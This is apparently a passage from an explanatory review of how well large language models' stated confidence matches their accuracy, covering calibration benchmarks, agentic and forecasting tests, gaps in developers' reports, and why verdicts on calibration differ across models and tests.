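Calibration errors fell by 7 to 10 points, nearly as much as accuracy rose. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's error dropped from 63% to 28%. These gains may be partly circular, because the checkers used models' own answers as one sign that a question was faulty. If the experts sided with the models too readily, accuracy and calibration would both improve automatically. However, human experts made the final decisions, and the models still do poorly on the repaired test, with errors above 30%.

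Other 2026 tests do not use the RMS error. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models for their confidence and computed their Brier scores. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, despite reasonable accuracy. This can happen when a model is overconfident. For example, on four-option questions, a guesser who always states 25% has a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better), while a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 100% scores 0.30.

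### Proofs, agents and forecasts

Machine-checked proofs need neither an answer key nor a judge. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asks models to write proofs for 398 problems in theoretical computer science and to state, while writing, the probability that each proof is correct. A program then accepts or rejects the proof, and the benchmark uses the same RMS error metric as Humanity's Last Exam. The probability refers only to that proof, so a model can give a low probability without doubting the theorem.

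Agents, which carry out a task over many steps, are harder to assess because one confident mistake can spoil everything after it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that checking only the final answer misses such mistakes. The final answers are poorly calibrated too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on agentic question answering. The models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often than that. In the test's "buried" condition, they stated confidence above 80% for 120 of the 167 wrong answers and below 50% for only 15. These counts are weaker evidence of miscalibration than the gap between confidence and accuracy, since even a calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong.

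A forecast has no right answer until the event happens, so the answer can't be in a language model's training data, and nobody can select questions that the model will get wrong, as they could for an exam. The drawbacks are that testers must wait for the results and usually have few cases. Brier's 1950 table had about 17 rain forecasts per class. With 17 forecasts and a true chance of one half, luck alone typically moves the observed frequency by 12 points. Many questions may also depend on one event, such as an election, and then a single surprise makes a forecaster look badly calibrated on all of them.

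### Calibration in developers' reports

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration methods exist but are not widely adopted. They found no calibration results in the reports for nine models: GPT-5.5, two other commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine reports give results on dozens of benchmarks. They acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

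The claim is about what developers publish, and outsiders have filled some of the gaps. Zhai and colleagues measured DeepSeek-V3.2, Tao and colleagues tested Qwen3, and Scale AI reported a calibration error of 76% for the larger GPT-OSS model on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam. These results tell us something about how such models behave, but they also support the complaint about developers. Anyone who runs the exam with its standard prompt already collects the confidences, so reporting the error would only add a column to the results table.

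The review used the Claude Sonnet 4.6 report, consulted in May 2026, so it is no evidence either way about the system cards, or safety reports, of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out that September. A penalty-based measure such as Anthropic's net score wouldn't settle the matter, because it rewards declining to answer without comparing stated confidence with accuracy.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat its absence as a methodological flaw. HELM's history suggests such a column can disappear once it becomes inconvenient. A column based on the percentages a model states is more likely to last, since it needs only the model's text.

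### New models or new tests?

When two models' calibration differs on the same test and measure, the difference comes from how developers built or trained them. The 2017 verdict on deep networks therefore came from a change in models, since LeNet-5 and ResNet-110 classified the same CIFAR-100 images. The improvement Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet in 2021 also came from a change in models, as did GPT-4's loss of calibration, which OpenAI plotted on the same exam questions before and after post-training.

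When one model gets two different verdicts on its calibration, the difference comes from the test or the measure of confidence. Image networks tested in 2019 became poorly calibrated when researchers blurred the photographs. OpenAI's o3-mini scored above 90% on MMLU, which left little room for overconfidence, but its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 80%. Harder questions therefore explain much of the poor calibration reported in 2025. The two verdicts on o1-preview's calibration on SimpleQA differed only because the measure of confidence changed.

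The change in verdict from "uncalibrated" for GPT-3 in 2020 to well calibrated for Anthropic's models in 2022 is harder to explain, because both the models and the way of pooling subjects changed. HELM tested GPT-3 and a 52-billion-weight Anthropic model on the same MMLU subjects, but this doesn't settle the question, because that Anthropic model was instruction-tuned and so wasn't one of the base models behind the 2022 result.
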